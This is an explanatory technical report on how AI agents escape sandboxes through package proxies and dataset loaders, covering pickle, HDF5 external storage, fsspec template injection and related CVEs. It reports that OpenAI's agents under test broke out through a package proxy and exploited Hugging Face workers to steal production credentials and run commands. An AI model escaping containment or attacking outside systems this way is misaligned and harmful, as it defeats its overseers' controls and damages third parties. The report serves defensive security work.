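# Sandbox escape and remote code execution through dataset loaders and proxies in AI agent systems

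## Where dataset loaders and proxies sit in an AI agent platform

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and react to what comes back. Nobody can say in advance which commands a model will produce, so operators of agent platforms run them in a sandbox: an environment that runs untrusted code while limiting what that code can read, change and contact. A coding agent that can edit one project folder but cannot open its owner's email is working in a sandbox. (Private users are less careful. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, gives anecdotal evidence that most people who use such agents run no sandbox at all.)

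A sandbox escape occurs when code inside a sandbox gains access that the sandbox was meant to deny. The escape can go through the sandbox itself or through the helper programs that operators put around it because agents need software packages, web pages and data. Proxies fetch things from networks that the sandbox cannot contact, and dataset loaders open files that somebody else made. Both take input from untrusted parties and often have access that those parties lack. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of their sandbox through a package proxy and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, through its dataset loaders.

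### One job, from task to result

Suppose an agent is asked to check whether a published accuracy figure holds up on a public dataset. The task first reaches the harness, the program that assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and executes the model's tool calls. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory management for hosted agents, describes the usual commercial layout, in which the harness, the agent's working files and its tool processes sit inside one small virtual machine per agent, while the model runs outside in a separate service. Other platforms put only the code the agent submits in the sandbox. With E2B, a cloud sandbox service described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent sends code over HTTP and gets back its printed output, including error messages.

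According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the most common sandbox is a Docker container, a set of processes that the operating system isolates by giving them their own view of files and the network. The platform starts a fresh container from a known image (a saved file system), runs the agent's code in it, and destroys it when the episode ends. The agent needs very few tools inside the container. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave models a terminal, a file editor and a way to signal that they had finished. The terminal mattered most, because a model can use it to install packages and write any other tool it wants.

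All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, notes that a single kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine that isolates one workload and has its own kernel, so code that compromises that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine. E2B runs on Firecracker microVMs, which start there in under 200 milliseconds according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. gVisor is a middle option that places a substitute kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. None of these determines what the code may contact over the network. The section "Isolation that holds when a proxy or loader fails" covers how well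 each one holds up.

The agent's script needs a statistics library that the sandbox image does not contain. On an ordinary laptop, the installer would download it from a public registry such as the Python Package Index. In the sandbox, the installer instead contacts a package proxy, which is an internal server that fetches and caches packages so that sandboxed code need not contact public registries. JFrog, which makes the widely used proxy Artifactory, describes the process in *Package and Repositories Use Cases*. When someone requests a dependency, the proxy pulls it from the relevant public registry and stores a copy, which it gives to the next person who needs it. Google Cloud describes its own product in nearly the same terms.

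One detail in the documentation matters a good deal for security. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* insists that such a repository is a proxy and not a mirror. A mirror holds copies that somebody loaded in advance, so in principle it could sit on a network with no way out. A proxy starts empty and fetches each package when a client first requests it, and for that it needs a live connection to the outside. It may also hold a username and password, or an access token, for the registry upstream. So the sandbox has no internet access and no registry credentials, and it is talking to a server that can have both. (Administrators can switch a repository to an offline mode, in which it serves only what it has already stored. That gives up the on-demand fetching for which most people install a proxy.)

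"Proxy" can also mean a network proxy, which relays traffic across a firewall. The manual for Apache Archiva, a retired package server, distinguishes this meaning from the first. The kind that matters for agents is the filtering proxy, a server that passes outbound traffic only to permitted destinations. For example, an operator might let agents read one documentation site and block everything else. Security engineers call network traffic that leaves an environment "egress"; a script in a container produces egress when it uploads a file to a website.

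After installing its library, the agent loads the data with a dataset loader, which is software that opens a dataset's files and configuration and turns them into rows a program can use. For example, a loader might unpack a folder of compressed spreadsheets into one long table. The access a hostile file can gain depends heavily on where the loader runs. If the loader is a library inside the agent's own container, the file can at first gain only the access the container already had. But platforms also run loaders on their own servers, in processes called workers, which often load files uploaded by strangers.

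Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes how the preview on a dataset's page is produced. A queue holds jobs, workers run them, and a database stores the results. One job lists the parts of the dataset, and another extracts the first 100 rows. A third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet (a compact table format) and publishes the result. The server does this work ahead of time so that visitors don't have to wait, so a worker may open a stranger's file before anyone has decided to look at it.

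Finally, the script prints a number, the harness passes it to the model, the model writes its answer, and the platform destroys the container. This does not reset the services around it. Packages the proxy fetched for the agent stay in the proxy's cache, indefinitely under JFrog's default setting.

### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes a real AI agent platform. OpenAI called it container-as-a-service (CaaS) and used it to train and evaluate models. Each run got its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container and varied its settings by workload. It intended some runs to have no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

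CaaS used what OpenAI calls internal package mirrors, including Artifactory, so that containers would not contact public registries themselves. This was meant to reduce direct external access and make installation more reliable. The word "mirror" is loose here, because OpenAI's first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026), described the same software as a proxy and cache for package registries, which in JFrog's vocabulary means a server with outbound network access.

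Some workloads could also use WebCache, an optional service that gave them access to internet content under central rules. OpenAI set these controls to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into which model had done what on the network. All three risks concern the traffic a container sends. None of them closely describes a container that sends only permitted traffic to a permitted internal server but gets that server to do something else.

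One of the tests OpenAI ran in this environment was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the software under attack ran in a separate container from the agent. OpenAI says the agents' only other network access was for installing packages through the proxy.

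Two features of the setup made it less isolated than its network diagram suggests. According to OpenAI, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so it was hard to distinguish one run from another at the proxy. The agents also shared an Artifactory instance that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see which packages agents in other sandboxes were installing, although OpenAI intended those agents to be fully isolated from one another.

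### The vocabulary of flaws

Security advisories use a small set of terms for what can go wrong in such services.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (RCE) | An outsider's ability to run commands on a machine over a network | A visitor uses a bug in a shop's search form to start programs on the shop's server |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Making a server send a request to a destination of the attacker's choosing | A site that previews links fetches an internal page that the visitor could not open |
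| Unsafe deserialization | Rebuilding objects from untrusted bytes in a way that can trigger code | A game restores a saved session, and the act of restoring it starts another program |
| Template injection | A program evaluates untrusted text as a template expression instead of treating it as plain text | A customer enters a formula as a name, and the mailing system computes it |
| Cache poisoning | Making a cache store untrusted content under a trusted name | A proxy hands out a stranger's package as if it were a well-known library |
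| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the vendor, so that no patch exists when an attacker uses it | Attackers exploit a browser bug of which the browser's maker has never heard |
| CVE | The public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability | CVE-2026-66384, which OpenAI lists, is a flaw in Artifactory's caching of container images |

### Two directions of attack

An attack from outside the platform starts when someone uploads a malicious dataset. A worker opens it, and a flaw in the loader lets the file's contents control what the worker does. The attacker needs no access to the platform beyond the ability to upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack in which a malicious dataset used two weaknesses in dataset processing to run code on a worker. Hugging Face called the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely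 exposed", which seems right, since opening strangers' files is the service these platforms offer.

An attack from inside out starts with code that is already running in the sandbox. That code has no route to the internet, so it attacks a service it is permitted to reach. Hostile code can get into the sandbox through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) or through malware that arrives because the model invented a package name, both of which *SideKernel* lists among other risks. The agent itself may also be the attacker, with no outsider involved, as it was at OpenAI.

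For a defender, the two kinds of attack differ partly in how quickly the attacker can adapt. Once the loader has processed a hostile file, its author has to upload another to try again, whereas code in a sandbox can send a request, read the reply and adjust for as long as the run lasts. The two attacks can also be combined. If an agent opens a hostile dataset inside its own container, the dataset's author now has code in the sandbox and can use it to target the package proxy.

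### Why a helper service belongs to the boundary

In both directions, any service that the sandbox can reach and that has more access than the sandbox is part of the security boundary. OpenAI later reached much the same view. Its workloads had no direct internet access, but that restriction proved insufficient because they could reach shared services offering "transitive paths outside the intended environment". Because such paths are transitive, if the proxy can reach a second server with still wider access, that server is also part of the boundary.

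"More access" has to include credentials and contact with other sandboxes, as well as network routes. An Artifactory server with no internet connection would still have linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. If a service has no access that the sandbox lacks, an attacker gains no new access by breaking it, however badly it is written.

An attacker can exploit a service of this kind in two ways. The attacker can run their own code on it and use its access directly, or get the service to misuse its access while running only the code its developers wrote. The second is the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged program uses its own authority to carry out an unprivileged party's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name and described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

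Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it a license to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

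The paper is still worth reading because Hardy looked for the line of code at fault and found that there wasn't one. Writing output to a file that the user names is a useful feature. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory, and a check for the directory would have blocked some legitimate requests. The code was correct until the staff added the license. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its license, and no way to specify which one a given write should use.

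Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that each identify a file and also carry permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks.

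Package proxies and dataset loaders both use their own permissions to act on input from less privileged parties, like the compiler in the confused deputy problem. A package proxy receives a request from the sandbox and carries it out with its own network access. If the request can send the proxy to a destination the sender chooses, the result is server-side request forgery (SSRF). When a dataset refers to another file, the loader opens that file with the worker's permissions, which the uploader never had.

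Hardy's point about code that becomes wrong also applies to package proxies. Developers who use a proxy usually have their own internet access, so a proxy that fetches slightly too much gives them little they could not get anyway. If the same proxy, with the same configuration, is connected to a sandbox that has no internet access, it becomes the only thing between untrusted code and the internet. The proxy's code has not changed and its old test results are still accurate, but they come from a setting where very little depended on the proxy's restrictions.

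## Dataset and model files that run code when loaded

Some file formats can include code that the loader runs when it opens the file, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug. The code runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. The two cases that matter most for AI platforms are Python scripts stored next to the data and pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

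### Scripts that came with the data

The `load_dataset` function in Hugging Face's Python library `datasets` takes the name of a repository and returns a table. The library can parse common formats such as CSV or Parquet by itself. For datasets that came in unusual formats or needed a lot of preparation, Hugging Face let authors add a loading script, a Python file with the same name as the dataset. According to *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), `load_dataset` ran that script by default. Because this happened automatically, users had no particular reason to look at the script.

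Zhao and colleagues found scripts that took advantage of this. One collected details of the operating system and its running processes, then sent them to an outside server. Another stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

At the time of that study, Hugging Face planned to stop running scripts automatically and to require users to set `trust_remote_code` to true first. Users would then have to choose to run a script, but the setting did not limit what the script could do once they agreed. Anyone who wanted the data in such a repository had to agree.

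The same scripts also caused problems for the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset previews. A reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* said that Hugging Face had disabled the preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", and advised authors to remove the script and upload the data in a supported format.

Version 4.0.0 of the library removed support for dataset scripts and the `trust_remote_code` option. It had been released by July 16, 2025, when an automated request on GitHub (2025) proposed upgrading a project to it. Loading an old script-based dataset now produces an error. The advice in the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, about one such dataset, is to use a converted copy or go back to an older version of the library. Going back also restores the ability to run scripts. An agent that hits the same error can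 find the same advice, so an operator who relies on the removal should set a minimum version of the library and check that nothing in the sandbox or on the workers has installed an older one.

Removing scripts eliminated one way to attack the loader, but dataset repositories still contain configuration. Attackers can exploit a loader that runs no scripts through template injection or features that read other files, which the next section covers.

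### The same option for models

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for models, also has a `trust_remote_code` option, and the need for it is harder to remove there. A model's weights are only numbers, so running the model also requires code that specifies how to combine them. When a research group invents a new architecture, the library doesn't have that code yet. The group therefore puts Python files in the model's repository, and Transformers runs them if the user sets the option.

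Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, searched the tags and file names of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face and found custom loading code in 36,697 (1.74%). These include repositories for popular models such as DeepSeek-R1. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released major open models.

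They also ran security analyzers over the Python files that could execute during loading. The results are less alarming than the totals suggest, because the most common finding by far was a low-severity warning about `assert` statements, and the signature that matched most often in their malware scan identified a 3D-visualization file format. The study is good evidence of how much code people run without reading it, but only weak evidence of how much of that code is hostile.

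The team also read about 600 developer discussions of the option. Many developers assumed it only allows metadata to be loaded. Others confused it with revision pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a repository, and thought that pinning a version turned trust on, or the reverse. Developers who misunderstand the option in these ways can't use it to give meaningful consent.

### Why opening a pickle can call a function

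Pickle turns a Python object into a stream of bytes and later rebuilds the object from them. Some objects have to do some work when they are rebuilt, such as an array that reads its values from a separate file, so pickle lets a class specify a function to call at loading time. The saved file contains the function's name and the arguments to pass to it.

A pickle file is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the interpreter that runs it. The interpreter reads instructions one at a time, keeps intermediate results on a stack, and returns whatever is on top of the stack at the end. Most instructions create ordinary values, but a few import a Python function or class by name and call it. The interpreter has no list of allowed functions, so it calls whichever one the file specifies. Legitimate files use this to rebuild arrays, but an attacker can write a file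 that calls a function to run system commands.

The call runs during loading, so inspecting the finished object cannot prevent it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that, when loaded, deletes the files on a developer's machine. Security researchers have publicized the danger since 2011. Loading such a file is the standard example of unsafe deserialization, which also occurs in package servers (see "Package proxies as a way out of the sandbox").

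Pickle spread through machine learning anyway because it is convenient and PyTorch, the main framework for building models, uses it to save them. Someone who loads a downloaded PyTorch file may run a pickle program without having heard of the format.

### How common these files are

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest search for actual attacks to date. For three months, the detection system they built scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system extracted code from loading scripts and model files without running it, traced whether sensitive data could reach somewhere like a network connection, and compared the code with known malicious patterns. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

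Researchers found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious loading scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras framework that stores Python code inside a model. Only 6,578 datasets had a loading script, so about one script in 730 was malicious, compared with about one model in 7,800. These counts include some proofs of concept by security researchers, which did no direct harm. They also leave out any malicious files the detection system missed, and no one had a reliable set of known attacks for estimating how many it missed.

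Files that could carry an attack are far more common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The two figures don't show a trend, because the earlier count included repositories of every age and old models stay popular for years. The later figure does suggest that most new, popular repositories do without pickle.

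Other counts are much larger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of April 1, 2025. Protect AI sells a scanner, and each issue it counted is a warning that may not concern malware.

### Two cases from 2026

CVE-2026-4372 is a flaw in Transformers that let a model run code even when the user had refused permission. The attack used the model's configuration file, which is written in JSON, a text format that can't contain executable code. According to MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the configuration could point the library to a repository the attacker controlled. The library then downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's full permissions, without applying the `trust_remote_code` check.

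The sources differ on which installations were vulnerable. MITRE lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, the disclosure by the company that found the flaw, narrows this to versions from 4.56.0 to just before 5.3.0, and only on machines that also had the `kernels` package. Both accounts agree that version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixes the flaw. SecurityBrief reports Pluto's estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months the flaw was live. That figure is a poor guide to the number of machines at risk, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and many machines would have lacked `kernels`.

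There is no public sign that anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none" on May 26, but the flaw was not publicly disclosed until June 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026).

The other case involved a fake repository rather than a flaw in a loader. In May 2026 somebody created Open-OSS/privacy-filter, an imitation of an OpenAI release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

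The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the download count "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the download count. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report, and HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised.

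A safer file format would not have helped those victims, because they ran the script themselves. A coding agent told to get a model working would read the same page and might well run the script too. In that case, the sandbox has to provide the protection.

### What the defences leave open

The most dependable defence is a file format that cannot express a function call. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights and no executable code, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has passed independent security audits. Parquet does a similar job for tables. Software that reads either format can still contain bugs, but an attacker would have to find one to exploit.

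Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. A model with a new architecture still needs Python code to define it, and CVE-2026-4372 worked through the configuration, regardless of the format of the weights. Authors who convert a model also tend to keep the old pickle copy for compatibility. Repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month in the March 2025 count. To benefit from safetensors, an operator has to make sure that the loader opens the safetensors copy and fails if there isn't one.

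Where pickle is unavoidable, a restricted loader can block calls to any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader, called weights-only loading, has been on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's approved list. Users of those models have to extend the list or turn the restriction off. Flair, a language-analysis library, turns it off inside its own loading function, so the user may never learn that it was off.

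The restricted loader has also had a vulnerability of its own. The restriction is still well worth having, in an up-to-date release.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single list with one for each library, derived from the library's source code. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Failing to load about one in five harmless models is a lot for everyday use, and an attacker might still do harm by combining functions that the list permits.

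Scanners examine a file before anyone loads it, and they don't stop harmless models from working. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the platform scans every file at each commit and shows the result as a badge. A missing badge can mean that the scan is pending or has failed, so it doesn't show that the file passed.

Qin and colleagues tested three scanners. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 697 harmless models, and Fickling flagged nearly all 697. ModelScan raised few false alarms but failed to finish on about 30% of the files. None of the three could analyze seven malicious samples, taken from earlier research, that exploited differences between how a scanner and a framework unpack a file. JFrog has separately found ways to bypass PickleScan, which have since been fixed. Qin's team also inspected all 21 popular models that Hugging Face had labelled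 "unsafe" and found nothing malicious.

False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Zhao and colleagues found 76 malicious pickle models among roughly 363,000 pickle files. If PickleScan's false-alarm rate in Qin's sample held across that whole collection, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms for each real attack. This estimate is rough because Qin's sample consisted mostly of files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. But even a tenth of that number would be about 120 false alarms for each real attack, enough that people will learn to ignore the warnings.

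DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, tries to assess how a file uses a function instead of relying on the function's name. It records what the pickle program would do and sends the suspicious parts to a language model for classification. On their benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. These are excellent results, but the same team built the benchmark and the scanner. The language model also processes text that an attacker partly controls, which makes prompt injection possible.

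Pinning a reviewed revision protects against a different danger, that a repository changes after someone has checked it. Siddiq and colleagues recommend pinning, and in one of their scenarios an attacker takes over a respected account and adds hostile code to a model that people already trust. A user who has pinned an earlier revision keeps getting the earlier code.

The protection pinning gives depends on how well the pinned revision was reviewed, and it prevents changes only to files in the repository. The script in the privacy-filter impostor fetched its commands from a public website, so its author could change the attack without touching the repository. A reviewer should therefore treat code that downloads more code as a reason to reject the revision.

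As of October 2025, none of the five model-sharing platforms that Siddiq and colleagues examined fully sandboxed custom code during loading, so whoever loads a file has to isolate it. For formats that can run code, that means loading the file in a sandbox with no credentials or network access, then saving the result in a format that can't run code.

| Format | Can loading run code? | Safe setting |
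|---|---|---|
| Dataset with a loading script | Yes, in versions of `datasets` before 4.0.0 | Use 4.0.0 or later, and convert old datasets to Parquet in a sandbox |
| Model with custom Python code | Yes, once the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true | Leave the option off; if the model needs it, review the code, pin the revision and load it in a sandbox |
| Pickle and its relatives (including most PyTorch `.pt`, `.pth` and `.bin` files) | Yes | Keep weights-only loading on in an up-to-date PyTorch; load anything it refuses in a sandbox |
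| Keras model in HDF5 format | Yes, if it contains a Lambda layer | Reject Lambda layers from untrusted authors |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Some operations can read or write files when the model runs | Run untrusted models in a sandbox |
| NumPy array files | Only if they contain pickled objects | Keep NumPy's restricted loading mode on |
| Safetensors | No | Require the safetensors copy, and use Transformers 5.3.0 or later |
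| Parquet and CSV | No | Keep the software that reads them up to date |

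## Data formats and configurations that misdirect a loader

Even when a loader runs no scripts and refuses pickle, a file's metadata can determine which other files the loader reads, which servers it contacts and how much memory it reserves. Heber and Pourmal (2026), in *HDF5 Audit Report*, call it trust-boundary confusion when an application treats a file as passive data, then follows the file's metadata with permissions that the file's author never had.

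OpenAI reports that its agents exploited three flaws in Hugging Face's dataset server in July 2026. One let them read local files without running any code, another let them run commands through a template, and the third returned part of a worker's memory. The first two came from features with legitimate uses.

### HDF5 external storage

HDF5 is a file format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can hold many named arrays, along with metadata that gives their shapes and types. The values are usually stored in the same file, but a feature called external raw storage lets the metadata list other files that hold them. For example, a laboratory can describe a huge instrument recording in a small HDF5 file without copying the recording.

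The feature lets whoever writes an HDF5 file choose which files the reader's computer will open, which is reasonable among colleagues who share a disk. It dates from HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998, according to *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* by the HDF Group, which maintains the format. The group acknowledges there that a feature designed for trusted scientific work now operates in public services that accept anyone's uploads.

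At Hugging Face, an agent published a dataset whose HDF5 file listed files on the worker as the source of its values. The worker opened them with its own permissions, without checking whether the uploader was entitled to them. The preview of the dataset's first rows then returned their contents, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. The agent also obtained the worker's source code, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

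The HDF Group describes this as a confused deputy problem and objects to calling the flaw an HDF5 vulnerability. The uploaded files were valid, the library behaved as documented, and a newer version would have left the worker just as exposed. Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its own dataset-processing software handles external references (Heber, 2026, *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*).

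The HDF Group is right about where the fix belonged, though it has an obvious interest in this distinction. The library is still partly at fault because it made the safe choice hard. Heber and Pourmal report that h5py, the usual Python interface to HDF5, had no direct way to ban external storage. Its maintainers described checking every dataset as possible but laborious, and developers tend to skip laborious checks. Like Hugging Face, Keras missed this check, so loading a model could disclose local files through the same feature (CVE-2026-1669).

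The HDF Group is working on a profile for untrusted files that would deny access to outside resources by default. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks developers which legitimate uses such a profile would break. Meanwhile, operators should refuse external storage unless a workload needs it, and their inspection tools should list outside references without following them.

The same policy has to cover three related features: external links, which point to objects in other HDF5 files; virtual datasets, which assemble one array from pieces of several files; and plugins, which are code the library can load, for instance to decompress data. If a service blocks only external storage, an attacker can still use these features.

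Heber and Pourmal rated only one of their fourteen findings Critical, the disclosure through external storage. If a service has access to sensitive files and still follows external storage references automatically, they advise its operator to contain it before the next job and within 24 hours of noticing.

### Virtual files in fsspec

The Python library fsspec gives programs one way to open files on a local disk, a web server or a cloud storage service. It includes a reference file system, a set of virtual files defined by metadata that lists where each file's real bytes are stored. For example, one entry might assign the name "temperature, 2020" to 5,000 bytes in the middle of a large archive file. Climate researchers can use this to present thousands of archived files as one array without copying them.

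A reference description gives its author more choice than HDF5 external storage does, because the author picks the kind of storage as well as the file. An address normally begins with a protocol such as `https`, which fsspec uses to select the code that fetches the data. If the address has no protocol, fsspec reads from the local disk. A loader for untrusted descriptions therefore needs a short list of permitted protocols, and it has to treat an address without a protocol as a request for local files.

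Hugging Face's server had a list of permitted URLs. According to the security company Elastic, the agent first tried to make the server contact a cloud metadata service, an internal address from which machines obtain their credentials. The list blocked these attempts. The agent then switched to reading local files, which worked because rules about remote addresses don't affect requests that stay on the machine.

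A loader meant to read only from the dataset's own folder can still read files outside it if it doesn't check paths correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes such a flaw in Hugging Face's `datasets` library. Some datasets consist of a folder of images or recordings and a metadata file that lists each file name. The library added the listed name to the folder's path without validating it, so a crafted name could lead to any local file the process could read.

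The library then embedded that file's contents in the dataset when the user saved or published it. A user who loaded a hostile dataset and uploaded a processed copy could have published their own secrets. The flaw affects versions through 5.0.0. Commit f989ef9 fixes it, so operators need a release that contains this commit. OSV does not link the flaw to the July incident.

The remedy is to resolve a path before checking it. Resolving means finding the actual location the path leads to, after following every step up to a parent folder and every symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another location). A check that only compares text would approve a path that starts with the permitted folder's name and then leads out of it, and the operating system would then open a file outside that folder.

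A loader can be misdirected when it writes files as well as when it reads them. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of `datasets` that unpacks archives. An attacker with access to the same machine can plant a symbolic link where the library is about to write and redirect the output elsewhere on the disk. The need for access makes the flaw less serious for most users, but not for people who share a server.

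fsspec's *Changelog* also lists two new limits on the reference file system, both added after version 2026.7.0. One keeps each read within the byte range its entry refers to, and the other keeps downloaded files within the folder the user chose.

### Templates inside a description

Ten thousand entries in a reference description may share the same long web address, so fsspec lets authors define the address once and insert it through a template. Authors can also generate many entries from one pattern, with a formula that computes where each stretch of bytes begins. fsspec does this with Jinja2, a Python template language commonly used to generate web pages.

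Jinja2 is much more powerful than the job requires. Besides inserting text, its expressions can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. Python objects are linked to their classes and, through those, to much of the running program. In an ordinary Jinja2 environment, a hostile expression can follow these links to a function that runs operating-system commands. A service that evaluates an uploader's templates in such an environment therefore lets the uploader run code inside the service.

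The second flaw in the dataset server was that it evaluated an expression from a reference description without even Jinja2's own restrictions, and the expression ran a command on the worker. The server should have treated the description as plain data. OpenAI says this was the first known case of one of its agents executing its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. The section "What a compromised loading worker can reach" covers what the agents did next.

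A safer default may already have existed by then. Version 2026.6.0 of fsspec stopped parsing templates in reference descriptions unless the application enables it. The version number suggests a June release, a month before the attack, although the changelog gives no exact date. The changelog lists the change under "Other", below the fixes, and doesn't mark it as relevant to security, so an administrator skimming for urgent updates could easily have missed it. OpenAI's account of the flaw doesn't give the version that Hugging Face's workers were running.

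Upgrading helps only if the application keeps the new default. A service that accepts uploads should never evaluate templates in them. It loses little by refusing, because authors can expand the templates on their own computers and upload the result, with every address written out and every offset as a plain number. The expanded file will be larger, but repetitive text compresses well.

The loader should then parse those numbers as numbers. If an offset field accepts only a whole number, an expression in that field causes an error. If the loader accepts text there and converts it later, the field can still contain an expression.

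Jinja2 also has a sandbox mode, which intercepts attribute lookups and method calls that it classifies as unsafe. Sandbox mode would have made the attack harder, but it has to recognize every way of doing something dangerous in a language as flexible as Python, and its developers have repeatedly missed one.

Python strings, for example, have a formatting method that can itself look up attributes, so the sandbox treats calls to it specially. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) records a bypass of this protection that used an indirect reference to the method. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* records another bypass, fixed in version 3.1.6, that used one of Jinja2's own filters. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) records a bug in the compiler that translates templates into Python. The bug let an attacker who controlled both a template's content and its file name run code whether or not the sandbox was on.

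Dataset loading does not require customer-written templates. For a product that does, sandbox mode is still the right setting, provided that the operator installs updates promptly and isolates the process.

### Hugging Face's first account and the later ones

According to the technical timeline, which Elastic dates to July 27, both attacks in the Hugging Face intrusion targeted the same dataset loader, which takes its instructions from a configuration. The first attack only read files, while the second ran code through a template flaw. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure had described both as "code-execution paths" and called the first "a remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like the kind of loading script that `datasets` had dropped a year earlier.

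The later account is more likely to be right, because by then Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI's investigation of its own agents led to the same description. The early wording could have misled defenders, who might have confirmed that no loader ran scripts and left external storage switched on.

### Memory errors in native parsers

Unlike the other two flaws, the third did not come from a feature working as intended. Python programs usually read complex formats with native parsers, which are libraries written in languages such as C. These languages are fast but don't automatically check that a read stays within the right block of memory. Asking for item 900 of a 100-item list causes an error in Python, but a C program may return whatever is in memory past the end of the list.

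This mistake is easy to make with file formats because the parser uses sizes and positions stored in the file to locate data. Suppose a header declares a block of 900 bytes, but the file contains only 100. A parser that compares the two sizes will stop. Without that check, it copies 900 bytes, and the last 800 come from adjacent memory, which may hold data from unrelated work. Security engineers call this an over-read. Writing past the end of a buffer, called an overflow, can crash the program or sometimes let an attacker take control of it.

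According to OpenAI, an agent used "a distinct HDF5 technique" to cause an over-read in a production worker. The over-read returned a limited segment of memory next to the data. OpenAI doesn't describe the segment's contents, identify the faulty function, or give a CVE for the flaw.

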